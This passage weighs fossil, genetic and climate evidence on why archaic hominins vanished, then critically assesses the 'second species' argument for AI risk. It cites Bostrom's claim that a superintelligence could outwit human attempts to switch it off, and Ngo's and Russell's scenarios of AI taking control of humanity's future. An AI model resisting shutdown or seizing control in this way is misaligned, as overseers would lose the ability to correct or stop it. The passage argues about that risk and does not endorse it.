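### Skhul, Qafzeh and Tinshemet

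The best evidence of a long stay comes from Skhul and Qafzeh, two caves in northern Israel where people usually classed as modern humans buried their dead between about 140 and 90 ka. The next skeletons in the region, from Kebara and Amud, are Neanderthals from roughly 70 to 50 ka. Modern humans reappear at Manot Cave at about 55 ka.

The simplest reading of the fossils is that Neanderthals replaced the first modern humans in the Levant, but both populations may have lived there for much of this time. A Neanderthal woman from Tabun, a cave close to Skhul, may be more than 100,000 years old, which would support an overlap. The two populations would then seem to alternate only because so few fossils survive.

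Yossi Zaidner's team describes a third burial site in *Evidence from Tinshemet Cave in Israel suggests behavioural uniformity* (2025). The human remains there are about 100,000 years old and were found with ochre, animal bones and stone tools. The team compared the cave with others in the region and found that people who looked like modern humans and people who looked more like Neanderthals made similar tools, hunted large animals and buried their dead, sometimes with ochre. The team thinks the groups came to share these habits because they met and interbred.

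The team assigns the remains in the Tinshemet graves only to the genus *Homo*, which weakens the comparison. Still, if the two groups were copying each other, modern humans could not have kept a cultural advantage for long, which would help explain why they did not displace their neighbours.

The two populations may also have had children together. Bouvier, Dambricourt Malassé and colleagues (2025), in *A new analysis of the neurocranium and mandible*, scanned the skull and jaw of a child from Skhul who died at age three to five, about 140,000 years ago. The inner ear has a modern shape, but the braincase is low and the jaw has no chin, so the team thinks the child may have been a hybrid.

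That is possible, but the team compared the child's inner ear with those of only two Neanderthals and one modern human. In Live Science's *140,000-year-old child's skull may have been part modern human, part Neanderthal*, Chris Stringer said that the Skhul people as a group still look mainly like modern humans, though they may have had some Neanderthal ancestry. John Hawks pointed out that human populations vary a lot even without interbreeding, and that only DNA could identify a hybrid.

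The Levant is a serious test because modern humans stayed there so long. If they lived beside Neanderthals there for 30,000 years, from 120 to 90 ka, a steady growth advantage of even 0.8 per cent per generation should have been enough for them to replace the Neanderthals, by the formula used earlier for competition. Either modern humans had almost no advantage there at that time, or the two populations were seldom in contact. Disease may have kept them apart, if Greenbaum and colleagues are right about the barrier in the Levant.

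### Modern human DNA in Neanderthals

Some early modern humans left DNA in Neanderthals. Hubisz, Williams and Siepel (2020), in *Mapping gene flow between ancient hominins through demography-aware inference*, traced about 3 per cent of the Neanderthal genome to mixing between 300 and 200 ka. In simulations, their method detected only about 30 per cent of the DNA from mixing at 250 ka, so the true share is probably higher. Liming Li and colleagues (2024) estimated a share of 2.5 to 3.7 per cent, from mixing at about 250 to 200 ka and again at about 120 to 100 ka. The later date fits the people of Skhul and Qafzeh, although nobody has recovered DNA from them.

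The number of people involved could have been small. If everyone had the same number of descendants on average, a 5 per cent share in an effective population of 3,000 is about 150 modern humans. Neanderthals may have absorbed them, as modern humans later absorbed some Neanderthals.

Yet Neanderthals eventually lost all their original mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes. The people of Sima de los Huesos, early relatives of the Neanderthals, had mitochondrial DNA like that of Denisovans, while later Neanderthals had a type closer to ours. Posth, Wißing and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary*, found an early branch of the newer type in a Neanderthal thigh bone from Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany. That branch split from those of other Neanderthals about 270,000 years ago, so the newer type had probably reached Neanderthals by then.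 It cannot have arrived before about 413,000 years ago, when it split from the modern human type. In 2020 Martin Petr and colleagues found that the Y chromosome had been replaced in a similar way, since Neanderthal Y chromosomes are closer to those of modern humans than to those of Denisovans.

If 5 per cent of the Neanderthals' ancestors were modern humans, each replacement had a 5 per cent probability by chance alone, and both together had a probability of only 1 in 400, as Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, points out. A slight advantage changes this considerably. The probability that a Y chromosome takes over is then about

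(1 − e^(−2 × N × s × p)) / (1 − e^(−2 × N × s))

Here N is the number of men, p is the starting share of modern human Y chromosomes and s is their advantage per generation. With 1,500 men, a starting share of 5 per cent and an advantage of 1 per cent, the modern human Y chromosome has about a 78 per cent chance of replacing the Neanderthal one. Petr and colleagues proposed that Neanderthal Y chromosomes were at a disadvantage because harmful mutations had built up in a small population. The same calculation works for mitochondrial DNA if N is the number of women.

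Reich objects that natural selection seems to have removed modern human DNA from important parts of the Neanderthal genome, so it would be strange for selection to have favoured such DNA in both these places. But Hubisz and colleagues found no convincing sign of selection against modern human DNA in Neanderthals.

Reich suggests instead that relatives of modern humans spread across Europe between 400 and 250 ka with a new method of making stone tools. As they advanced, they had children with so many local people that only about 5 per cent of their descendants' DNA came from the original group. If the people at the front gained 10 per cent local ancestry at each step, 28 steps would reduce the original group's share to that level. The newcomers' Y chromosomes would survive if sons always belonged to their father's group. That would not explain the survival of their mitochondrial DNA, which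 in Reich's simulations required an advantage of at least about 5 per cent.

If Reich is right, the Neanderthals were partly descended from the people who arrived in the earliest encounter, so that encounter was not a failure. His simulations show only that this could have happened. The last expansion was different, since modern humans crossed Europe after 50 ka and ended up with about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

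### Grotte Mandrin

At the rock shelter of Grotte Mandrin, modern humans may have failed to displace Neanderthals after a much shorter stay. *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France* (Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues, 2022) reports nine human teeth from the site. The identifiable ones were Neanderthal, except for a modern human child's milk molar from a layer dated to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago. Neanderthal teeth lay above and below it. *The three waves* describes Mandrin as the only known place where a modern human layer lies between Neanderthal ones.

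The tips of the ridges beneath the molar's enamel were worn, so the team reconstructed them in three ways. All three versions matched modern humans. But the Natural History Museum's *Oldest evidence of modern humans in western Europe discovered* notes that children's teeth vary a lot. The team did not risk sampling the human teeth for DNA because horse teeth from the site had so little. Slimak's team later recovered a genome from Thorin, whose remains came from a younger layer, so the child's tooth may be worth sampling.

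The stone tools in the child's layer also differ from those above and below. They include many small, regular points, some less than a centimetre long. Wear on the points suggests that people used them as arrowheads, according to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026). Slimak and colleagues found very similar points in collections from Ksar Akil in Lebanon, a site that also contained modern human bones. The Lebanese layers seem to be about 10,000 years younger, which is hard to explain if the people at Mandrin brought the technique from there, but the dates of those layers are disputed. In Science News' *Homo sapiens may have reached Europe 10,000 years earlier than previously thought*, Clive Finlayson objected that one tooth cannot show who made the tools. Neanderthals or people of mixed ancestry could have made them.

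Slimak told Science News that the newcomers numbered at least several dozen and used the shelter for about 40 years. Soot on pieces of the shelter's wall suggests they arrived within about a year of the previous Neanderthal stay. Neanderthals later returned, and modern humans did not live there again until about 44 ka at the earliest.

If the newcomers were modern humans with bows, better weapons were not enough to keep them there. But their stay was too short to reveal much about long-term competition. Forty years is less than two generations, and even a 5 per cent growth advantage would have added only a few people to a group of 40 in that time. The newcomers may have moved on or died in a bad winter, without Neanderthals playing any part.

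### Populations that left no descendants

Modern humans also disappeared from places where nobody has found Neanderthals. *Early presence of Homo sapiens in Southeast Asia by 86–68 kyr* describes modern human bones, about 70,000 and 77,000 years old, from Tam Pà Ling, a cave in Laos. Genetic evidence suggests that all living people outside Africa descend mainly from a single expansion no earlier than 60,000 to 50,000 years ago, so the earlier people in Laos probably left few or no living descendants. Other archaic hominins may have lived nearby, but a small population far from its relatives could have died out even without rivals.

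The people of Ranis left no living descendants either, although they lived only a few thousand years before modern humans were the only humans left in Europe. So an early group's disappearance is not good evidence that Neanderthals defeated it.

Climate is a likely reason that early modern humans did not displace Neanderthals in the Levant. *Speleological and environmental history of Lida Ajer cave, western Sumatra* notes that the early migrants probably left Africa along corridors of suitable land that opened when the climate improved. When the deserts of northeast Africa and Arabia dried out again, the people at Skhul and Qafzeh would have had fewer newcomers to replace their losses. Neanderthals could also have moved south as the north became colder.

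### What had changed by 50 ka

A late genetic change would explain why people with modern skeletons did not displace Neanderthals at first, but Klein's date of 50,000 years ago is probably too recent for a change that all living people share. A change around 200,000 years ago could explain the failure at Apidima, whose people may have left Africa before it spread, but it would not easily explain the later failures at Skhul and Qafzeh. Smaller genetic changes may have followed, since braincases kept becoming rounder until about 35,000 years ago. The early failures are strong evidence only against the simpler idea that *Homo sapiens* was superior from the start.

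Accumulated culture fits the evidence from the Levant better. Modern humans and Neanderthals there had much the same tools at 100 ka, but by 50 ka modern humans were making blades and small points that Neanderthals mostly did not make. Emily Hallett and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in Africa also began to live in a wider range of habitats, including forests and deserts, about 70 ka. Migrants who could cope with unfamiliar country would have depended less on a few good routes. But groups with newer tools could still disappear, as happened at Ranis and, if the tooth there is from a modern human, at Mandrin.

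There is only poor evidence for the idea that more people in Africa could have meant more migrants, and so more chances for one group to succeed. Powell, Shennan and Thomas estimate that sub-Saharan Africa had reached the population density of early Upper Palaeolithic Europe by about 101 ka, before modern humans disappeared from the Levant. The ancestors of today's people outside Africa were also still few when they mixed with Neanderthals. If numbers decided the outcome, the important growth probably happened after people had left Africa.

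A favourable climate can help explain when people left Africa, but earlier migrants had favourable periods too. To explain why the last expansion lasted, we would also need another factor, such as better technology.

Chance may account for several of the failures. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the descendants of a single newly arrived band seldom fill a region of 100 bands. If modern human bands were 5 per cent more likely than Neanderthal ones to take over each empty territory, the newcomers would fill the region only about 1 time in 20, and five separate arrivals would all fail 78 per cent of the time. Even with a 50 per cent advantage, all five would fail about 13 per cent of the time. Modern humans could therefore have had a real advantage and still failed a few times soon after arriving. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the Levant, because once a population is established,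 an advantage has more time to outweigh luck.

The competition explanation can still hold if the number of modern humans that a region could support rose over time, through culture or a change in climate. The network explanation can hold under the same condition, because more contact between groups could have caused that rise. Violence and disease are harder to judge as explanations, because either could have protected the Neanderthals at first and harmed them later.

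The earlier encounters are more of a problem for the idea that Neanderthals were just too few to last. Some Neanderthals already lived in small, isolated groups more than 100,000 years ago, yet Neanderthals lived in the Levant after the people of Skhul and Qafzeh had gone, and they returned to Mandrin. Small numbers did not stop them from resettling land while other Neanderthals still lived within reach.

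## What happened to Denisovans and other Asian hominins

If modern humans caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, other archaic hominins should also have disappeared soon after modern humans reached them. Asia had at least four such groups, all now extinct: the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* on Flores, *Homo luzonensis* in the Philippines, and *Homo erectus*, a much older species that lived on Java for about a million years. A fair test requires dates for the last archaic hominins and the first modern humans nearby in each case, and in Asia both dates are often poorly known.

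### From a finger bone to a population

Geneticists inferred that the finger bone from Denisova Cave came from a large population, not a small local group, because people across Asia and Oceania carry related DNA. But for nine years every confirmed Denisovan fossil came from that cave. DNA seldom survives in warmer parts of Asia, so nobody could check whether archaic skulls already in Chinese collections were Denisovan.

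Proteins last longer than DNA, and a genetic difference between populations sometimes changes a single amino acid in a protein. At one position in collagen, every Denisovan tested so far has lysine, while Neanderthals and modern humans have arginine, according to *Xujiayao Denisovan Fossils* (2026). In 2019 researchers used proteins to identify a Denisovan jaw from Baishiya Karst Cave, 3,280 metres up on the Tibetan Plateau. *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives its age as at least 160,000 years. *A male Denisovan mandible from Pleistocene Taiwan* (2025) identified another jaw, which a fishing dredge hauled up from the Penghu Channel. It is either 10,000 to 70,000 years old or 130,000 to 190,000 years old.

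The first nearly complete Denisovan skull came from Harbin, in northeastern China. Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like* reports that the palaeontologist Qiang Ji received it in 2018 from a man who said his grandfather had found it while building a bridge in 1933 and hidden it in a well. The skull is at least 146,000 years old. It has a heavy brow and held a brain as large as a modern human's.

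The geneticist Qiaomei Fu, who had worked on the finger bone, found no DNA in the skull's bone or tooth. But *The proteome of the late Middle Pleistocene Harbin individual* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports 95 proteins recovered from the skull, with three amino acid variants typical of Denisovans. Fu then found a little mitochondrial DNA in the plaque on the skull's only remaining tooth, and it was closest to that of early Denisovans from Siberia.

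The skull is probably Denisovan. Fu's team found 27 DNA variants known only from Denisovans, and the proteins also point to a Denisovan. Xijun Ni, who helped to describe the skull in 2021, told Vernimmen for *Scientists discovered a new kind of human with its pinkie bone* (2025) that the DNA might be his own, because he had handled the skull so often. Much of the DNA was contamination, but a modern handler could not have left the 27 Denisovan variants.

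Researchers identified more Denisovan fossils in 2026, including some from Bianfu Cave in Yunnan that are 170,000 to 130,000 years old. Hawks (2026), in *New Denisovans from China’s southwest*, notes that the confirmed Denisovan sites lie between 23° and 51° north, a wider range of latitude than Neanderthals occupied. He thinks that all the archaic human fossils from China in the later Middle Pleistocene, up to about 130,000 years ago, are Denisovan.

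Two worn teeth from Chuanshan Cave in Guangxi, at least 100,800 years old, do not clearly match a known lineage. *Denisovans in Southern China and One Tooth That Won't Fit* (2026) reports that one of them has a protein variant otherwise found only in Chinese teeth assigned to *Homo erectus*. According to People's Daily Online's *Fossils extend Denisovan range into subtropical south China, reveal unknown human lineage* (2026), the researchers suggest that an unknown lineage lived there, perhaps in a refuge. Their protein evidence consists of only three informative positions, which is very little support for a separate lineage. If the lineage was real, nobody knows when it ended.

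### The argument over *Homo longi*

Ji, Ni and their colleagues named the Harbin skull *Homo longi*, "dragon man", before anyone had identified it as Denisovan. Denisovans had no formal species name, so Ni argues that they should take this one if the identification is correct. Chris Stringer agrees that *Homo longi* is the appropriate name. In 2021 he preferred *Homo daliensis*, after a skull from Dali, as Popular Science's *The debate over ‘Dragon Man’* reported.

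A third name, *Homo juluensis*, was based on the large skull bones from Xujiayao in northern China. It has looked harder to defend since October 2026, when Song Xing, Fu and their colleagues found the Denisovan version of collagen in two of the 20 fossils from the site. They also argued from anatomy that most other archaic skulls in East Asia are Denisovan. That wider claim is less secure, because skulls can look alike without belonging to one population. In *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) searched for skulls that matched features predicted from Denisovan DNA. Two of the three best matches were Harbin and Dali, but the third was Kabwe 1, from Zambia.

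Svante Pääbo prefers not to use species names for Denisovans or Neanderthals, because they had fertile children with each other and with modern humans. He told Vernimmen that if they must have a species name, he would call them all *Homo sapiens*.

The name *Homo longi* can make several extinctions look like one. *Homo longi, Denisovans, Neanderthals, and other archaic hominins in eastern Asia* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it provisionally for the East Asian Denisovans, but also suggests that it may cover several populations that separated long ago. Some could have died out before any modern humans arrived, while others met them.

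### The last Denisovans

At Denisova Cave, Denisovan DNA last appears in sediment between 51,000 and 45,000 years old. Hawks points out in *Legs of the last Denisovans* that modern humans first appear in the sediment at about the same time. The timing suggests that modern humans replaced Denisovans there, but the range covers 6,000 years, so the cave could have stood empty for many generations between the two groups.

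A rib from Baishiya may be a later trace of Denisovans. Xia and colleagues identified it as Denisovan and dated its layer to between 48,000 and 32,000 years ago, but the rib could be older than the layer if it had moved. To check, the team measured how far the rib's collagen had decayed, and found about the same decay as in other bones from that layer. However, bones from the two layers below had decayed by similar amounts, and the lower layer may be more than 60,000 years old. Xia and colleagues also cite Denisovan DNA from the rib's layer, though Hawks notes that the team that found the DNA thought the latest of it might have come from older, disturbed sediment.

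The most precise late date comes from a shin bone, Penghu 3, dredged from the same channel as the jaw. Radiocarbon dating puts it at 45,600 to 44,500 years old. An earlier estimate, based on the uranium the bone had absorbed, put it at more than 160,000 years old. Hawks finds the radiocarbon date convincing because it came from purified collagen, and he wonders how many other uranium dates on Asian fossils are as badly wrong.

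The bone could still be older than its radiocarbon date. If it is more than 160,000 years old, almost none of its original carbon-14 is left, and modern contamination making up about 0.4 per cent of its carbon would be enough to produce this date. Two animal bones from the channel also gave dates of over 40,000 years, but the same kind of contamination could have affected all three. A second laboratory could test this by dating a single amino acid, as others have done with late Neanderthal bones.

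A Denisovan molar from Longchuan Cave in Guangxi is at least 42,600 years old. It could be older, so it does not show that Denisovans survived until then.

At least some Denisovans probably lived until about 45,000 years ago, and the genetic dates for mixing with the ancestors of Papuans are compatible with some surviving until 30,000 or 25,000 years ago. The date when modern humans reached them is also unclear. A 40,000-year-old skeleton from Tianyuan, near Beijing, has clear genetic links to the main expansion out of Africa. Several Chinese caves have produced fossils said to be of modern humans from 120,000 to 70,000 years ago, but critics dispute their dates or their position in the ground.

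Modern humans and Denisovans certainly met, since living people have Denisovan DNA. Some Denisovans may also have inherited DNA from modern humans. Kaifu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Denisovan leg bones from Taiwan reveal large body size*, describe a thigh bone with a strong ridge along the back, like those of later modern humans. They suggest that its owner had modern human ancestors or led a similarly active life. DNA from the bone could show which explanation is right.

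Competition is a reasonable explanation for the Denisovans' disappearance, because they seem to have lived much as Neanderthals did. Nitrogen in the Penghu shin bone suggests that this individual ate a lot of meat from large mammals. At Baishiya, about a fifth of the identified animal bones have marks from butchery or other human work. Modern humans hunting the same herds would have left Denisovans less food.

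A single change in climate poorly explains the disappearance of all Denisovans. Bence Viola, who has excavated at Denisova Cave, told Scientific American that Denisovans were "extraordinarily adaptive", since they survived Siberian winters and also lived on the Tibetan Plateau and in humid lowlands. Cold that emptied the Altai could have left southern China habitable. If the Denisovans were several isolated populations, each could have died out from a different cause.

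### *Homo floresiensis*

When researchers announced the discovery of *Homo floresiensis* in 2004, they thought its best skeleton was about 18,000 years old. Modern humans had reached Australia long before the skeleton's supposed date, so they seemed to have shared the region with a much smaller-brained species for tens of thousands of years. That would have been a strong counterexample to the idea that archaic hominins soon disappeared wherever modern humans went.

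The date came from charcoal near the skeleton. Thomas Sutikna and colleagues later excavated more of Liang Bua cave and found that erosion had cut a slope into the old deposits, which younger sediment had then covered. The charcoal came from this younger sediment, although it lay at about the same depth as the bones. In 2016 the team dated the bones to between about 100 and 60 ka, and the last tools attributed to the species to about 50 ka.

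Modern humans may have arrived soon afterwards. Toolmakers at Liang Bua began to use much more chert, a fine-grained stone, at about 46 ka, and the cave has hearths from about 41 ka onwards. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* found no sign of deliberate fire in the deposits associated with *Homo floresiensis*. The gap between the two species could be about 4,000 years if measured from the last *H. floresiensis* tools, or 14,000 if measured from the last bones. Either gap is small enough for them to have met elsewhere on the island.

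Michael Gagan and colleagues proposed another cause in 2025. They estimated from a stalagmite in a cave near Liang Bua that yearly rainfall fell by more than a third between about 76 and 61 ka. Summers then stayed dry for thousands of years. *Stegodon*, a small relative of elephants whose bones are common at Liang Bua, declined at about the same time. The team suggested that *Homo floresiensis* left the area as water and prey became scarce, and might then have met modern humans nearer the coast.

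How much the loss of *Stegodon* mattered to *Homo floresiensis* depends on how it got its meat. The same study of Liang Bua concluded from tooth and cut marks on *Stegodon* bones that Komodo dragons usually fed first and left *Homo floresiensis* the poorer parts. A scavenger can starve when large animals disappear. But if *Stegodon* provided only scraps, *Homo floresiensis* must have lived largely on other food, and the loss would have done less harm.

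If drying caused the extinction, we also need to explain why the species survived earlier climate changes. According to *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis*, its ancestors reached Flores about 1.0 to 1.27 million years ago, so the lineage lived through many ice ages. *Direct dating of Pleistocene stegodon from Timor Island, East Nusa Tenggara* notes that the *Stegodon* of Flores had also survived earlier shifts between wet and dry conditions, and mentions a volcanic eruption as a possible cause of its extinction. The drying after 76 ka may have been unusually severe, but the stalagmite record is too short to compare it with most earlier droughts.

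All of this evidence comes from one cave. Komodo dragons also disappear from the Liang Bua deposits at about 50 ka, but they still live on Flores. *Homo floresiensis* could likewise have lasted thousands of years longer on another part of the island. Nobody has yet recovered DNA from the species. A 2018 study of short-statured people who live near Liang Bua found Neanderthal and Denisovan ancestry but no sign of a contribution from *Homo floresiensis*.

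### *Homo luzonensis*

*Homo luzonensis* is known from 13 teeth and bones of at least three individuals, all found in Callao Cave. Florent Détroit and colleagues named the species in 2019 because of its unusual combination of features. The molars are very small and simple, while a curved toe bone resembles those of much older African hominins that climbed trees. Hominins had butchered a rhinoceros on Luzon long before, about 700,000 years ago, but nobody knows whether *Homo luzonensis* descended from them.

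The fossils are 67,000 or 134,000 years old, which shows only that the species was alive then. It could have died out soon afterwards or survived until modern humans arrived. The oldest modern human bones in the Philippines may be about 47,000 years old, with an uncertainty of more than 10,000 years, but they come from Tabon Cave on a different island, Palawan.

Some researchers have suggested that *Homo luzonensis* was a kind of Denisovan, partly because the Ayta Magbukon of Luzon have so much Denisovan ancestry. If so, modern humans interbred with it. But Denisovans had very large molars, unlike *H. luzonensis*, so the suggestion needs support from proteins or DNA, which the Callao fossils have not yet yielded. No local evidence points to a particular cause of extinction.

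### *Homo erectus* on Java

In the early 1930s, excavators found 12 partial skulls and two shin bones of late *Homo erectus* at Ngandong, beside the Solo river. In 1996, a team dated animal teeth from the site to between 53,000 and 27,000 years ago, which suggested that *Homo erectus* was still alive when modern humans arrived. Yan Rizal and colleagues later dated the river terraces and the bone bed much more thoroughly, and concluded in 2019 that the bones were 117,000 to 108,000 years old.

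The oldest widely cited modern human remains near Java are teeth from Lida Ajer, on Sumatra, from about 73,000 to 63,000 years ago. The first secure remains on Java are later. Modern humans therefore appear in the region at least 35,000 years after the last known *Homo erectus*, so on the present dates they played no part in its disappearance. Rizal and colleagues pointed instead to the spread of rainforest, which replaced the open woodland where *Homo erectus* had lived.

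*Homo erectus* could still have lived on after Ngandong. Suppose archaeologists had ten dated *Homo erectus* sites on Java, scattered at random over the million years between the species' arrival and Ngandong. The sites would be about 110,000 years apart on average. If the species had then survived for another 35,000 years, there would be a 73 per cent chance of finding no site from that time. The real chance is probably lower, because younger sites usually survive better, but it is still too high to treat Ngandong as the species' end.

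The identity of the Ngandong people is not entirely settled either. Hawks lists them among possible Denisovans. If they were Denisovans, the last *Homo erectus* on Java would be older than Ngandong, and one Denisovan population might have disappeared long before modern humans arrived.

### The four cases compared

| Population | Last appearance | First modern humans nearby | Evidence of contact | Candidate causes |
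|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denisovans | About 45 ka; possibly after 40 ka at Baishiya | 51–45 ka at Denisova Cave; 40 ka near Beijing; earlier claims disputed | Certain, from DNA in living people | Competition, absorption, small isolated populations, regional climate |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Bones about 60 ka; tools about 50 ka | Probably about 46 ka at Liang Bua | None | Drying, loss of *Stegodon*, an eruption, modern humans |
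| *Homo luzonensis* | 67 or 134 ka, from one cave | Perhaps about 47 ka, on Palawan | None, unless it was a Denisovan population | Unknown |
| *Homo erectus* on Java | 117–108 ka | About 73–63 ka on Sumatra; later on Java | None | Spread of rainforest |

### Climate as a general cause

In 2020, Pasquale Raia and colleagues looked for a common cause of extinction among *Homo* species. They combined more than 2,750 archaeological records with simulations of past climate to estimate the temperatures and rainfall each species could tolerate, then calculated how much of the world had those conditions over time. *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals all lost much of their suitable climate shortly before they disappeared. The team concluded that climate change was the main cause of past extinctions in our genus, though competition with modern humans may have made matters worse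 for the Neanderthals.

The pattern is based on only three extinctions, so it could be a coincidence. If suitable conditions were shrinking sharply for a third of the period studied, all three extinctions would fall in those phases by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If they were shrinking sharply for half of it, that would rise to 12.5 per cent. Even if the link is real, it does not show that climate change alone was enough to cause the extinctions, because modern humans survived the same changes that Neanderthals faced.

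Counting species is also difficult. *Homo heidelbergensis* may have evolved into later populations instead of dying out. Hawks thinks some Chinese teeth usually assigned to *Homo erectus*, including some from Zhoukoudian, came from early Denisovans. Nature Asia's *Ancient teeth hint at interactions between archaic humans* (2026) describes a different interpretation of such teeth, in which the two populations lived side by side and interacted. Reassigning a few fossils could change both the range of climates a species is thought to have lived in and its estimated extinction date.

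Raia and colleagues left out Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*, which have too few dated sites for this kind of analysis. Their result is therefore most informative about extinctions that happened before modern humans spread through Asia, when there were fewer possible causes other than climate.

### Which cases count as replacement

Modern humans now live everywhere these archaic populations did, so they eventually succeeded all of them. But the Denisovans and Neanderthals are the only ones that modern humans certainly met and then outlasted. The timing at Denisova Cave fits replacement by newcomers, but it cannot show how the Denisovans there disappeared, and other Denisovan populations may have ended differently.

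*Homo floresiensis* could be a third case. The species had lived on Flores for about a million years, and its disappearance within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival, if confirmed, would be a striking coincidence unless modern humans were involved. But the severe drying was just as close in time to the disappearance, and no find shows that the two species were on the island at the same time. A securely dated *Homo floresiensis* bone from after 46 ka would show that they overlapped and greatly strengthen the case that modern humans were involved.

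We cannot tell whether modern humans caused the extinction of *Homo luzonensis*. The evidence from Java suggests that they did not cause the extinction of *Homo erectus* there, though fossils from a later date could change that. Only two of the five populations clearly met modern humans, which is far too few to give a useful rate of replacement for human evolution or for arguments about AI. Those two cases are also not fully independent, because Neanderthals and Denisovans were close relatives who lived in similar ways and met the same expansion of modern humans.

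## The argument from displaced species to AI risk

People who worry about advanced AI still cite the fate of the Neanderthals and other animals as a warning. If humans build machines more capable than themselves, the machines might do to humans what humans did to their relatives. Writers on AI call this the second species argument.

### The argument in four steps

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set it out roughly like this:

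1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating with one another.
2. If another "species" appeared with greater abilities of this kind, it would come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. Advanced AI will in effect be such a species.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

"Species" is a loose term here, since the argument does not require AI to breed or evolve. Evidence about apes and Neanderthals bears directly on the first premise, which is a claim about the past, but it cannot test the third, which is a forecast about technology.

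The second premise does not follow from the first. If greater ability made humans dominant, then it can be enough for dominance, at least over animals that do not understand what is happening to them, but it need not be enough every time. "Dominate" could also mean either that humans lose control of their future but go on living, or that they die out.

### The off switch and the gorilla problem

In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the Neanderthals to answer people who think humans could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not switched off humanity, though both had good reasons to. He answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who can foresee threats and plan around them. In *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) quote his next step, that a superintelligent agent could do the same, and much better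 than people can.

This argument works better for chimpanzees than for Neanderthals. Nobody has found evidence that Neanderthals tried to stop modern humans and were outwitted. They may not even have known they were being replaced, since a growth advantage for modern humans of a few per cent per generation would have been too small to notice in a lifetime. The Neanderthals' history therefore better illustrates a slow, unnoticed decline than a failed attempt to stop a rival.

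In the same talk, which The Daily Grail's *Philosopher Says We Should Begin Planning Now* quotes, Bostrom also said that chimpanzees are about twice as strong as fit men, pound for pound, but that their fate depends more on humans than on themselves.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks whether humans could keep their autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He thinks this is possible, and much of the book is about designing machines that are unsure what people want and so let people correct them.

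Russell's warnings have since become more urgent. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his warning that the race between companies could risk human extinction. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says people might coexist with advanced AI indefinitely, and even flourish, if they work out how to build in safety from the start. But he thinks the decisive moment comes before any loss of control, when too little time is left to solve the problem. Most of the people he talks to believe that moment has already passed.

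Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed version in 2020. He broke the argument into four claims: people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and such AI would gain control of humanity's future. The argument needs all four to be true, so if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance.

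Ngo was most confident in the first claim and least confident in the second. He pointed out that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence. A machine could be brilliant at answering questions without that drive. He also accepted that his reasoning about what AI would want might rely too heavily on what people are like.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to the single premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight" and uses it to make the danger easy to imagine when he has only a couple of sentences to explain it. The short version is hard to refute because it claims little. A danger can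 be frightening whether its probability is 1 per cent or 90 per cent, and this version doesn't help readers judge which is closer.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes in a passage quoted by Grace and colleagues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, since only one can be. This resembles competitive exclusion, with power in place of food. Two populations can share a valley if they eat different things, but they cannot both be dominant. Altman's argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI would want to be dominant.

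### Living apes and vanished hominins

Chimpanzees and gorillas are alive and Neanderthals are not, so the two comparisons support different conclusions about AI.

All seven living species of great ape other than humans are endangered or critically endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests. But people can also decide to protect them. Mountain gorillas increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, after rangers and vets spent decades looking after them. The equivalent for humans would be to survive on terms set by AI, and those terms might be kind or harsh.

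The hominin version of the argument is bleaker because none of our closest relatives is left. A commenter on the online post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* writes that humans outcompeted, displaced and extinguished every other large-brained social ape that evolved after the human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago. The commenter thinks humans will probably be next.

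That goes well beyond the evidence. Most of those species had disappeared before *Homo sapiens* existed. The hominin version of the argument depends on the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, and the role of modern humans is uncertain even in their disappearance.

Comparing the two versions also suggests that the outcome does not depend only on the size of the gap in intelligence. Humans are much further ahead of gorillas than they can have been of Neanderthals, yet gorillas survived. A likely reason is that gorillas mostly eat leaves, stems and fruit in forests that few people used until recently, while Neanderthals hunted the same herds as modern humans. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires knowing how much AI would compete with people for the same things, as well as how intelligent it would be.

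### Whether intelligence made humans dominant

Grace and Young list three objections to the second species argument. One is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

Elephants are more intelligent than beetles but have not displaced them, which shows that a more intelligent animal need not take over. However, the two hardly compete, and the comparison depends on what dominance means. Beetles are far ahead in number of species, with about 400,000 named, while there are three living species of elephant. If dominance means being able to decide whether another species lives, humans have it over many species, and neither elephants nor beetles have it. Intelligence may make little difference below some level and a great deal above it. If so, only humans are above that level, and nobody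 can check whether intelligence was enough by itself or other things were needed too.

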